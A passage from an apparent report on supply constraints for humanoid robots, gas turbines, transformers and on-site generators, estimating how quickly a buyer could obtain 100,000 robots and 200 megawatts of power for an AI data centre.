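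Installations of robotic arms have grown slightly faster than their long-term trend. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

### Actuators and reducers

Actuators, which move the joints, account for 40% to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. A typical actuator contains an electric motor with permanent magnets, a reducer, bearings, an encoder that measures the joint's position, and electronics that control the current. Some also contain a sensor for torque, or turning force. Actuators that push or pull in a straight line use a screw to convert the motor's rotation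 into linear motion.

A reducer with a ratio of 100 to 1 turns a motor's 3,000 revolutions a minute into 30 and, ignoring friction, multiplies the torque by 100. Its teeth must fit together very closely, because a little looseness at a robot's shoulder becomes a large error at its hand.

Humanoids use three main kinds of reducer. In a planetary reducer, small gears circle a central one. A cycloidal reducer has a disc that rolls around inside a ring of pins. In a strain wave reducer, a rotating oval core presses a thin, flexible gear against a rigid ring. To find the most humanoids that current production could support, Denain and Rivière divided the world output of each kind by the number in one robot:

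| Reducer | Typical joint | World output per year | Number per humanoid | Maximum humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thigh | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbow | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrist | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

A humanoid robot needs reducers, sensors and motors, so whichever runs out first limits production. Planetary and cycloidal reducers would run out first, at 500,000 humanoids a year, or about 30 times the 2025 output. Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders would run out at 1.25 million a year, and motors at about 4.5 million.

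These limits assume that humanoid makers get the world's entire supply. Makers of robotic arms need many of the same gears, so the practical limit is lower until suppliers expand.

More dexterous hands would lower the limit further. The robot in this calculation has 22 reducers and simple hands. McKinsey counts 28 actuators in the body of Tesla's Optimus and 50 more in its latest hands. If each of those 50 needed a strain wave reducer, the robot in the table would use 62 instead of 12, and current output would be enough for only about 190,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand, which would reduce the limit to about 107,000. They add that finger joints need much smaller reducers than other joints, so existing production lines might not be suitable. However, designers can use other mechanisms in fingers, and many jobs don't need human-like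 hands. The robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

Reducer makers can expand much faster than chipmakers because they do not need cleanrooms. Denain and Rivière think output could at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, which is consistent with suppliers' current plans. They consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand surges. Chinese suppliers accept low profit margins and invest aggressively. They also work close to the robot makers, so they can revise designs quickly.

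McKinsey expects strain wave reducers to be harder to scale up than cycloidal reducers, because making them requires specialised tools and measuring equipment, and customers take a long time to approve a new supplier. This is compatible with Denain and Rivière's calculation of which reducers would run out first at today's output, since cycloidal reducers could run short first even if a shortage of strain wave reducers could last longer.

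Low demand also discourages expansion, because suppliers will not pay for large production lines until they expect several years of steady orders, which robot makers cannot promise while their robots are expensive and unproven. As with older chips in 2021, a buyer who guaranteed payment could remove this obstacle. Some suppliers are already preparing to expand. Bosch has agreed to supply components and produce motors for the German robot maker Neura Robotics, and another large car-parts company signed three humanoid actuator partnerships in five months.

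### Roller screws and magnets

McKinsey considers planetary roller screws an even greater risk than strain wave reducers. These screws turn rotation into a strong push by spreading the load over several threaded rollers. Few companies make them, lead times are long, and robot designers have few substitutes. Denain and Rivière calculate that current output could support 1.5 million humanoids a year, three times the limit from reducers. Roller screws would therefore limit production later than reducers, unless robot makers switch to stronger designs that use more of them.

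The magnets in the motors are also a risk, because their supply depends heavily on China. The strongest contain neodymium, a rare-earth metal. According to McKinsey, China has about 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and 90% of its refining and magnet processing, and recent changes to its export licensing have made supply less predictable. Elon Musk has said that a shortage of magnets affected Optimus production. A robot maker outside China could have to stop production even while Chinese factories had plenty of magnets to sell, because the exporter would need a licence. Offering more money would not necessarily help.

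### Building robot factories

A company in China can build a robot factory in six to nine months at best, although 10 to 12 months is more usual. Denain and Rivière base the faster figure partly on Tesla's Shanghai car plant, which started trial production eight months after construction began. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more.

Converting a car plant takes six to ten months in the United States. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to electric vehicle production. Conversion saves little time in China because new plants are built so quickly there.

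Tesla's experience in Fremont, California, fits this estimate. It stopped making two car models there in early May 2026 and converted their production line to make its Optimus robot. By 21 October it had installed most of a line that could make a million robots a year (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026). But Musk expected that reaching that rate would take another year, perhaps longer. Tesla's written update for the quarter gave no production target (EconoTimes, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*, 2026). Converting a car line might therefore take six months, and reaching full production another 12 or more.

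Tesla is also building a plant in Texas, where it eventually wants to make 10 million robots a year. Construction began at the end of March 2026, and most of the main steel frame was up by September, according to *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026).

To estimate the floor space that humanoid production needs, Denain and Rivière started from RoboFab, the 70,000-square-foot plant of the American company Agility Robotics. Agility's target is 10,000 robots a year, but they assumed that the plant would reach only 60% of that:

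- 6,000 robots ÷ 70,000 square feet ≈ 0.09 robots per square foot per year
- 10 million robots ÷ 0.09 ≈ 110 million square feet

That is about 20 times the size of Tesla's car plant in Texas. Car factories have a similar output for their size, about 0.1 vehicles per square foot, which makes the estimate more credible.

Plants like UBTech's new one would need somewhat more space. It has 14,000 square metres, or about 150,000 square feet, to make 10,000 robots a year, according to TechRadar's *China’s UBTech opens world-first factory that builds a humanoid robot*. Making 10 million a year at that density would take about 150 million square feet. However, the plant can finish a robot every ten minutes, so it could make 10,000 in about 1,700 hours, less than a fifth of a year. Running day and night could raise output several times without a larger building, if UBTech had enough parts and workers.

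Denain and Rivière estimate that 20 such plants would require about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. They base the staffing figure on battery and car plants. RoboFab is due to have 500 employees, and the same number per square foot would mean almost 800,000 across the 20 plants. Larger plants should need fewer people for each robot, but the difference suggests staffing could be a bigger obstacle than the main estimate implies.

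### How fast production grew in wartime

During the Second World War, governments ordered car factories to make weapons and paid for whole new industries. Denain and Rivière compared how fast output grew before and after the start of several emergencies like this. In the table, a multiplier of 2 means output doubled each year. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the later multiplier divided by the earlier one.

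| Product | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small pilot-view drones, worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

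For robots, Denain and Rivière use a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2, a range that covers the planes, tanks and shells but not the synthetic rubber or drones. Synthetic rubber may be a better comparison for humanoids than they allow, because that industry also started from almost nothing, though it took four years to build even with enormous government funding. Drone production grew much faster in Ukraine than worldwide, as small workshops, rather than ordinary factories, expanded output to more than 2 million a year.

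Denain and Rivière also apply the speed-up to humanoid robots. They suppose that growth slows before demand surges at the end of 2027, leaving output at 200,000 a year and doubling every nine months, which multiplies it by 2.5 each year. A speed-up of 1.4 would raise this annual multiple to 3.5, and one of 2.2 would raise it to 5.5. After three years, output would be between about 9 and 34 million a year, which they give as roughly 10 to 30 million.

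Demand for capable robots could surge much more than demand did in any of these emergencies, since the robots could replace a large share of the world's manual workers. But wartime governments could order companies to change what they made, which an ordinary buyer cannot do.

### The forecast for 2030

The limits on factories and parts point to slower growth than the wartime comparison. If demand surged at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving about two years of fast production before the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière expect these yearly rates of output by then:

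| Humanoids per year | How likely |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on time |
| Over 15 million | Possible only if things go unusually well, especially with reducers, and probably only with simple hands |

The starting point of 200,000 humanoids a year looks reasonable given output in 2026. If makers produce 60,000 in 2026, reaching 200,000 in 2027 would require output to grow about 3.3 times, slightly less than it grew in the past year. Under Tesla's plans, its two plants would together have a capacity of 11 million a year, which is above the plausible range for the whole world in 2030, but Tesla has not said when it expects to reach that capacity.

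### Durability and repair

Producing millions of robots would not help much if they soon broke. In his debate with Cotra, Lee doubts that current humanoids come close to the human body in durability, energy efficiency or cost of repair. His example is a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. He also thinks robot hands are far behind human ones, which have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right amount of force.

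Little's law, used earlier for wafers in a fab, shows how much durability matters. In the long run, the number of robots in service equals the number entering service each year multiplied by their average working life in years. With 100,000 new robots a year and no repairs, the results would be:

| Average working life | Robots in service |
|---|---|
| 1 week | About 1,900 |
| 3 months | 25,000 |
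| 1 year | 100,000 |
| 10 years | 1 million |

Making robots last ten years instead of one would enlarge the workforce as much as building ten times as many factories, although the benefit would take years to appear. Repair can extend a robot's life, but it needs labour and parts. If every robot in a fleet of 100,000 needed one new reducer a month, repairs would use 1.2 million reducers a year, more than half the 2.2 million needed to build the whole fleet.

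Cotra thinks poor software is a bigger obstacle than poor hardware. If she is right, a better AI could make existing humanoids useful without waiting for new designs, and growth in humanoid production would matter immediately. Lee accepts that frequent breakdowns would be tolerable if an AI needed only a thousand bodies, because it could keep repairing or replacing them. But he thinks a self-sufficient AI would need far more, since it would have to work in mines and forests, on telephone lines and in many other scattered places.

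According to Lambert, Tesla's Optimus robot still can't handle general tasks, mainly because of its software, but its hands are also fragile and suppliers struggle to maintain quality at higher volumes. Tesla uses most of the robots for testing, training and data collection. The version it plans to sell still has to pass stricter durability tests, so current output is a poor measure of how many useful robots the company could supply.

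### Timing the 100,000 humanoids

The sample order was equal to six years of world output at the 2025 rate, but growth in 2026 has greatly shortened the wait. If the projection of 60,000 robots for 2026 is right, makers are producing about 41,000 in the second half, a rate of 82,000 a year. If China makes 100,000 in 2026, including 40,000 in the first half, its second-half rate is about 120,000 a year.

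The table uses both rates. For a new or converted plant, it assumes the buyer pays for the capacity to make 200,000 robots a year and output rises steadily from zero to that level over 12 months, so the plant would make 100,000 robots in that time. It would need 2.2 to 3 million square feet, no more than Ford's plant in Louisville.

| Source of the robots | Time to receive 100,000 |
|---|---|
| All world output, with no further growth | 10–15 months |
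| All world output, doubling every six months | 5–7 months |
| A fifth of world output, doubling every six to nine months | 14–22 months |
| New plant in China or converted car plant in the US | 18–22 months |
| New plant in the West | 3 years or more |

A buyer with priority everywhere could thus have 100,000 humanoids in 5 to 15 months, but many would be small or made for entertainment. Full-size robots of one design would more realistically take 18 to 22 months, provided a working design already exists. Reducers should not add much to the wait if the hands are simple, since the order would use about a fifth of a year's output of planetary and cycloidal reducers. If each robot's hands contained 50 strain wave reducers, the order would use about half of the world's annual output of them.

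The buyer could get some of the work done sooner with machines other than humanoids. Factories are expected to install 100,000 industrial robots, most of them arms, about every eight weeks in 2026. Lee points out that for most tasks a simpler robot can already do 90% of the work more cheaply than a humanoid, if a person brings it the parts. An arm on a wheeled base could fetch some of those parts itself and might handle much of the maintenance in a data centre, where the floors are flat.

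Drone makers produce 100,000 drones in a little over two days. Drones could inspect power lines and carry light loads, but they could not replace a pump. Quadrupeds could inspect rougher ground, but making 100,000 of them would take more than a year at the 2025 rate. Humanoids or people would still have to do jobs that require both reaching awkward places and skilled handling, such as climbing a pole to replace a cable.

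## Why turbines and transformers take years to arrive

A single large gas turbine could supply the 200 megawatts in the sample order. But manufacturers quote three to five years or more for a new one, longer than an ordinary buyer would wait for the accelerators or the robots. The power also has to pass through transformers, and large ones take years to arrive too.

### Blades and rotors

In a heavy-duty gas turbine, a compressor squeezes incoming air, burners heat the air with natural gas, and the hot gas expands through rows of blades that spin a shaft. The shaft drives both the compressor and a generator. GE Vernova's 7HA.03, one of the largest models, produces about 430 megawatts.

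The gas that reaches the first row of blades is hotter than the melting point of the blades themselves. They survive because cooler air flows through narrow channels inside them and a ceramic coating protects the outside. To make a blade, a foundry does roughly the following:

- forms a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling channels and moulds a wax blade around it
- dips the wax in ceramic slurry many times, letting each coat dry, then melts out the wax
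- pours a nickel alloy into the ceramic mould under vacuum and lets it solidify
- dissolves the core, then heat-treats, machines, coats and X-rays the blade

For the most advanced blades, the foundry draws the mould slowly out of the furnace so that the metal solidifies as a single crystal. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and the boundaries between them are weak at high temperatures.

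A turbine's rotor, the heavy spinning part that holds the blades, starts as large ingots. A forge presses them into shape, heat-treats them and uses ultrasound to check for hidden cracks, because a rotor that broke at full speed could destroy the plant. Few forges in the world can handle pieces this large.

These blades and forgings are the main bottlenecks, according to two experts from the Electric Power Research Institute quoted in POWER Magazine's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix in 2030*. Manufacturers have shipped some large turbines without rotors or blades and added them later on site. In Instrumental's *Turbine Manufacturing is a Limiting Factor in the AI Datacenter Build Out*, Siemens Energy staff also named large castings and forgings as the tightest bottleneck. Finding another supplier may not help much, because many forges already serve several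 turbine makers.

Manufacturers do not usually publish how long a turbine takes to build, but older lead times give an upper limit. Lead times were two years just after the pandemic and are now five years or more, according to Javier Cavada, who runs Mitsubishi Power's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (S&P Global, *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026). The two years probably included some waiting for a production slot, so a turbine should take no more than two years to build when suppliers have spare capacity.

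A smaller manufacturer can deliver faster. In July 2026, Italy's Ansaldo Energia announced an order for eight turbines for a Texas data-centre project, with the first deliveries due in 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Each turbine produces about 80 megawatts, so three would cover the sample order.

### GE Vernova's queue

The energy company GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts of gas turbines under contract at the end of June 2026. Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) divides this into 53 gigawatts of firm orders and 63 of slot reservations, which are paid claims on future production that are not yet firm orders. The company expected to reach a production rate of 20 gigawatts a year in the third quarter of 2026, 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030.

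The table shows how long the factories would need to fill those contracts, assuming output stays at 20 gigawatts in 2027 and reaches 27 in 2029.

| Period | Output (gigawatts) | Contracts left at the end (gigawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2026 | 10 | 106 |
| 2027 | 20 | 86 |
| 2028 | 24 | 62 |
| 2029 | 27 | 35 |
| 2030 | 30 | 5 |

The last 5 gigawatts would take another two months, so a customer who joined the queue in mid-2026 would receive a turbine in early 2031. That matches *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026), which reports that in July GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031.

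The lead time for a turbine is about four years and eight months. If building it takes at most two years, the customer waits at least two years and eight months for work to start, which is most of the lead time.

The calculation may be slightly optimistic. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) reports that GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said the company was more than halfway to being fully contracted for 2031. At 30 gigawatts a year, that would mean more than 15 gigawatts of contracts for 2031, not 5. The company may be planning for a slower increase in output than the table assumes, or some earlier slots may still be free.

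The delivery dates also depend on whether the expansion succeeds. GE Vernova shipped 3 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, 116 gigawatts would take almost ten years to deliver, although shipments vary a lot from quarter to quarter.

The queue could also shrink if customers gave up their reservations. Firm orders alone would keep the factories busy until about the end of 2028. GE Vernova (2026) said in March that customers were taking 6 to 18 months to convert a reservation into an order, and somewhat longer for slots in 2031, because they still had to arrange fuel and construction.

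GE Vernova had 62 gigawatts under contract at the end of September 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025), and the queue nearly doubled over the next nine months. In the second quarter of 2026, customers signed for 20 gigawatts, almost seven times what the company shipped that quarter.

That pace has since slowed. On 28 October 2026 Strazik told investors that turbine orders and slot reservations had both fallen (Martucci, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*, 2026). Company-wide orders were still up 96% from a year earlier, at $29.3 billion (*GE Vernova*, German market report, 2026). The company's total order book reached $197 billion (ServerNews, *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*, 2026), but this includes servicing and grid equipment.

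The queue shortens only when customers sign contracts for less capacity than the factories ship, so a slowdown in new contracts may not be enough to shorten it. In July GE Vernova expected to have at least 125 gigawatts under contract by the end of 2026. If it reaches that total, the next free slot would be in about October 2031, based on the calculation in the table.

### Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi

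Siemens Energy quotes a shorter wait of about three years. According to Jaffe, it had a backlog of 69 gigawatts in August 2026 and expected to deliver 15 to 16 gigawatts in its financial year. At that rate the backlog would take about four and a half years to clear, but at the rate of the latest quarter, when it shipped 6 gigawatts, clearing it would take just under three. In June the company was booked out until its 2028 financial year, and slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026).

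Mitsubishi has a smaller backlog but a longer wait. Jaffe puts the backlog at 32 to 35 gigawatts of large turbines, up from 23 gigawatts in 2025. Cavada said the company was signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034. Mitsubishi plans to double its 2024 capacity, but its finance chief said it would not necessarily seek twice as many orders right away.

Even the planned expansions may not catch up with demand. BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook* forecasts that manufacturers worldwide will add 35 gigawatts of yearly capacity by 2030, bringing the total to 102. Siemens Energy expects the world to install 110 to 120 gigawatts a year in the coming years. If both forecasts are right, queues will still be growing in 2030.

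### Why manufacturers expand cautiously

Turbine makers have expanded for a boom before and regretted it. Manufacturers took orders for 51 gigawatts of heavy-duty turbines in the United States in 2025, a level last seen in the early 2000s, according to S&P Global. Orders slumped for a long time in between, and averaged less than 10 gigawatts a year over the past 20 years. In December 2017 General Electric announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business. BloombergNEF says that past busts led to plant closures and bankruptcies, and warns that weaker AI demand or cheaper batteries could bring another.

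Turbomachinery Magazine (2025) explains that a new factory takes many years to pay for itself and that every parts supplier faces the same risk. If a turbine maker expands but its blade foundry does not, the new assembly line will stand idle. A manufacturer with a full order book also loses little by waiting to expand, since customers are already paying more and signing up years ahead.

GE Vernova has limited its risk by putting new machines into existing plants. It had installed about 325 by mid-2026 and expected to have about 400 by the end of the year. Moses Sutton, a BNP Paribas analyst quoted by Jaffe, says firm orders will determine whether it expands to 30 gigawatts a year. A payment guarantee could remove much of this caution, as with car chips, but the buyer would still have to wait for foundries and forges to expand.

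### What an earlier slot is worth

Siemens Energy's head of investor relations said in June that customers were already willing to pay a premium for faster delivery, because speed now matters more to them than efficiency. Prices are also rising for everyone. In April, GE Vernova (2026) expected its orders for the first half of the year to be priced 10 to 20 points higher per kilowatt than those of late 2025.

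A rough calculation shows why an AI company could outbid most other customers. Suppose a turbine costs $600 per kilowatt, or $120 million for 200 megawatts. Suppose the 100,000 accelerators cost $30,000 each and lose a quarter of their value every year. Leaving them without power for a year would then waste $750 million, so the buyer could pay several times the normal price for a turbine that arrived a year sooner and still save money.

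In April, traditional customers such as utilities held about 80% of GE Vernova's contracted turbine capacity, and 20% was explicitly for data centres. Data-centre buyers could therefore get up to five times as many of its turbines by taking over every other customer's production slots, although some utilities are probably already buying turbines to supply data centres. Some displacement has already happened. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said orders from data centres and the United States had led many other customers to postpone their decisions.

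### How a large transformer is made

Raising the voltage for transmission saves energy, because the same power then needs less current and the heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current. Sending 200 megawatts at 13,800 volts takes about 8,400 amps in each of three wires. At 345,000 volts it takes about 335 amps, which cuts the losses in the same wires by a factor of 625.

A transformer has two or more copper coils around a steel core. Alternating current in one coil magnetises the core, and the changing magnetic field drives a current in the other. The ratio of turns in the coils sets the ratio of the voltages.

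Workers build a transformer's core by stacking thousands of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel. The steel's crystals line up with the magnetic field, so less energy turns into heat. Few mills make this steel, and the United States has only one producer, Cleveland-Cliffs.

Workers wind a transformer's coils by guiding paper-covered copper onto a slowly turning form. This step is hard to automate because most large transformers are custom designs. A new factory has to train its winders before it can reach full output.

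A transformer's paper insulation absorbs moisture from the air, which would weaken it, so the factory dries the assembled core and coils in a vacuum oven for several days. It then seals them in a steel tank and fills the tank with oil. The factory tests the finished transformer, including with voltage surges that imitate lightning. If it fails, the factory may have to open the tank and rewind a coil. The transformer can weigh hundreds of tonnes, so moving it may require a special railway wagon.

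### How long buyers wait for transformers

In 2010, before the current shortage, the average lead time for a large power transformer was 5 to 12 months from an American factory and 6 to 16 months from a foreign one, according to the US Department of Energy. By mid-2025 the average had more than doubled, with the research firm Wood Mackenzie putting it at 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up transformers, which connect power stations to the grid. The International Energy Agency said that year that the largest transformers could take up to four years.

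If a transformer still takes 5 to 12 months to build once its order reaches the front of the queue, waiting for a production slot and materials accounts for roughly 60% to 80% of a 128-week lead time. The smaller distribution transformers that serve streets and buildings are less scarce. Wood Mackenzie expected US supply in 2025 to fall 10% short of demand for them, compared with 30% for power transformers.

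The shortage continued in 2026. POWER Magazine's *Cracking the Power Supply Chain Code* reports multi-year lead times for large transformers, high-voltage switchgear and transmission cables, and growing competition for electrical steel and copper. Data centres have added a lot of demand. They ordered $900 million of grid equipment from GE Vernova between January and October 2025, according to Utility Dive, and more than $5 billion in the first half of 2026.

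Prolec, a transformer maker that GE Vernova took over fully in February 2026, had a $5 billion backlog in April and had brought in nearly $500 million of revenue in about two months. At that rate, the backlog would take about 20 months to clear. That figure is an average across all of Prolec's products, so the wait for its largest transformers is probably longer.

Better organisation can also raise output. Prolec changed how workers assemble transformer tanks, which cut the hours they spent correcting mistakes by nearly 70% and increased tank output by nearly 40%. That would increase the number of finished transformers only if tanks were the bottleneck, and Prolec has been working separately on speeding up its winding.

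New transformer capacity takes two or three years to add. Prolec has put about $300 million into plants in the United States and Mexico, and its spending is due to peak in 2026 to support sales in 2028, according to StatementDog's *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. In September 2025, Hitachi Energy announced a $457 million transformer factory in Virginia, which it plans to open in 2028. Both projects will need more core steel and winders.

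GE Vernova also agreed in October 2026 to buy the parts supplier Trench for $9 billion. Trench makes coils, measuring equipment and bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current through a transformer's tank wall. It has 11 sites and more than 800 customers, according to MarineLink's *Trench Group to Be Acquired by GE Vernova* (2026). Owning Trench could let GE Vernova give its own transformers priority for parts, but the purchase does not increase the supply of bushings.

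### Taking over another buyer's slot

At 20 gigawatts a year, GE Vernova produces 200 megawatts of turbines in less than four days. Moving an order that size to the front of the queue would therefore barely delay other buyers, and the buyer's own wait would depend mainly on how close the turbine was to completion.

| Source of the turbine | Wait for delivery from December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Another customer's finished turbine | Weeks |
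| Another customer's half-built turbine | Up to about a year |
| New turbine, with first claim on blades and forgings | Up to about two years |
| New order from Siemens Energy | About three years |
| New order from GE Vernova | Four to five years |
| New order from Mitsubishi | Five years or more |

The turbine would have to match the local grid's frequency. Large turbines turn at 3,600 revolutions a minute for the 60-hertz grids of North America and at 3,000 for the 50-hertz grids of Europe and most of Asia, so an American buyer could not simply take a turbine meant for Germany. A site without a grid connection could use either kind, as long as its other equipment ran at the turbine's frequency.

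The buyer would also need a transformer, which it could take from another customer in the same way. A new one would take perhaps 5 to 12 months if the buyer were at the head of the queue. Inside the site, many smaller transformers have to lower the voltage again. If each handled 2.5 megawatts, 200 megawatts would require 80.

A contractor then has to build the gas plant, and American firms that can do this are taking bookings through 2031, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply chain bottlenecks threaten US data centre power ambitions*. The quickest option would probably be to buy a project already under construction, with its turbine, transformer, contractor and site. If the foundations were ready, installation and testing might take another six months to a year.

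A buyer who persuaded another customer to sell such a project might therefore have 200 megawatts in 6 to 12 months instead of five years or more. This would not work for very large orders. BloombergNEF's figures imply that the world can now make about 67 gigawatts of gas turbines a year, so a buyer who wanted that much would have to displace every other customer for a year.

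## Faster ways to get electric power

Many data centres avoid the wait for a heavy-duty turbine by running dozens of smaller generators beside the building. Others use solar panels and batteries, take over sites that already have a grid connection, or agree to use less electricity when the grid is short of power.

### Small gas-fuelled generators

Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, give these delivery times and installed prices for the end of 2025:

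| Generator | Power of one unit | Delivery time | Price per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-derived turbine | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months, or 12 for some smaller models | $1,700–2,000 |
| Small industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | $1,500–1,800 |
| Piston engine | 3–20 MW | 15–24 months | $1,700–2,000 |
| Fuel cell | 0.325 MW | Weeks to install, plus any wait for a production slot | $3,000–4,000 |

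An aircraft-derived turbine is a jet engine fixed to the ground, with a longer shaft that turns a generator. Because aircraft engines have to be light, some models fit on a pair of truck trailers. Installation usually takes two to four weeks, compared with about two years for a large power station. Some companies rent out truck-mounted turbines, so if one is available, a customer doesn't have to wait for a factory to build one.

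Buyers can also avoid part of that queue by using rebuilt engines. ProEnergy turns the cores of old Boeing 747 engines into generators of about 50 megawatts each. Its supply depends on how many suitable engines airlines retire. New turbines of any size need heat-resistant blades. Four companies make most of the Western supply of these blades, both for power stations and for passenger and military jets.

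Piston engines work like car engines but can be 14 metres long. They run much cooler than turbines, at about 600 to 700 °C, so most of their parts can be made of ordinary iron, steel and aluminium, which makes production easier to expand. But the larger models are heavy and can take ten months to install.

A fuel cell produces electricity without burning its fuel. Oxygen ions pass through a hot ceramic layer and combine with hydrogen from natural gas, which drives a current. Bloom Energy, which makes nearly all the fuel cells that data centres order, assembles small modules that workers can set on concrete pads. The cells use about as little gas as the most efficient large power stations, but they wear out in five or six years. At the end of 2025 the largest operating plants of this type, mostly in the United States and South Korea, each produced tens of megawatts. One of the largest is the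 utility AEP Ohio's 72.9-megawatt installation for an Amazon data centre in Hilliard.

On-site power usually costs more than grid power, mainly because the site needs its own spare machines. To supply 200 megawatts reliably, Pandey and colleagues suggest nine 30-megawatt turbines, with seven running, one ready to start and one free for maintenance. For a 200-megawatt plant in Ohio, Meta's partner Williams chose 30 machines of four types with a combined capacity of 306 megawatts, apparently because those were what it could get in time.

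The extra cost of on-site power matters little to an AI company. If on-site power cost 5 cents more per kilowatt-hour, 200 megawatts would cost an extra $88 million a year. Leaving the sample order's 100,000 accelerators idle for a year would waste about $750 million, under the assumptions used earlier for turbine slots.

### xAI's data centres in Memphis

xAI, an AI company that is now part of SpaceX, was the first to use small generators on a large scale. Utilities had indicated that power for its first big data centre, Colossus 1, would take years. According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, truck-mounted generators from the rental company VoltaGrid reached the site, a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in June 2024. The first computers were running by September. Tom's Hardware reports that there were initially 14 generators of 2.5 megawatts each. xAI later added rented gas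 turbines, and aerial photographs showed 35 at the peak. It built the data centre in 122 days and doubled its computing power in another 92, according to Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!*.

The grid connection took longer. In January 2025 the site was still using temporary generators while the local utility arranged a substation, paid for by xAI, to supply the first 150 megawatts (Fortune (2025)). That power had arrived by May, about 11 months after the first generators. A second substation later brought grid power to 300 megawatts, judging by satellite images. xAI then removed most of the turbines and kept 12, which have a total capacity of about 198 megawatts.

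A newsletter article, *The Factory That Changed Everything*, says xAI built both substations itself for $24 million each and cut construction time to 97 days, from the utility's 12 to 18 months. If so, most of those 11 months were spent on something other than construction.

The generators also had trouble keeping up with the computers' demand, which jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. These jumps put damaging twisting forces on the turbine shafts. xAI added 150 megawatts of Tesla batteries to smooth out the swings, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026).

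For its second site, Colossus 2, xAI bought a former Duke Energy power station in Southaven, Mississippi, in July 2025. It installed the turbines there and ran power lines across the state border to the data centre in Memphis. The on-site capacity grew quickly:

| Date | Generators at Southaven |
|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 18 mobile turbines |
| Late 2025 | 27 turbines, 495 MW |
| Mid-May 2026 | About 59 turbines, 1,300 MW |
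| July 2026 | About 1,775 MW |

The July figure comes from Scientific American and the others from Cleanview. Over the year, xAI added an average of roughly 150 megawatts a month. By August the site could power 946 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

SpaceXSI plans to remove all 69 mobile turbines by July 2027 and replace them with 41 permanent ones totalling 1.2 gigawatts, according to its *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates*. The plans for the permanent plant include eight of ProEnergy's rebuilt jet engines, and Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* reports that xAI has installed eight such machines. xAI has also ordered five heavy-duty turbines, totalling 1.9 gigawatts, from the Korean manufacturer Doosan.

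Colossus 2 joined the grid of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility, in late November 2026. Elon Musk said the 500,000-volt connection would add almost a gigawatt. TVA publicly welcomed the project, according to Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026), but it has not confirmed Musk's figure. Its last documented approval was for more than 100 megawatts (Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026)). The connection came about 16 months after xAI bought the Southaven site, and the data centre had already been operating since January.

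Few other companies could have done the same at the same time. xAI accounts for about 1,140 megawatts, or 67%, of the order book of Solaris, its main turbine rental partner, which leaves about 560 megawatts for all other customers.

### Solar panels and batteries

A solar-powered data centre charges batteries during the day and runs on them at night. The data-centre developer Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have operated one in Sparks, Nevada, since June 2025. It has 12 megawatts of panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used electric-car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported that power was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, which is equivalent to about 70 hours of interruption a year. The US grid averages about six hours.

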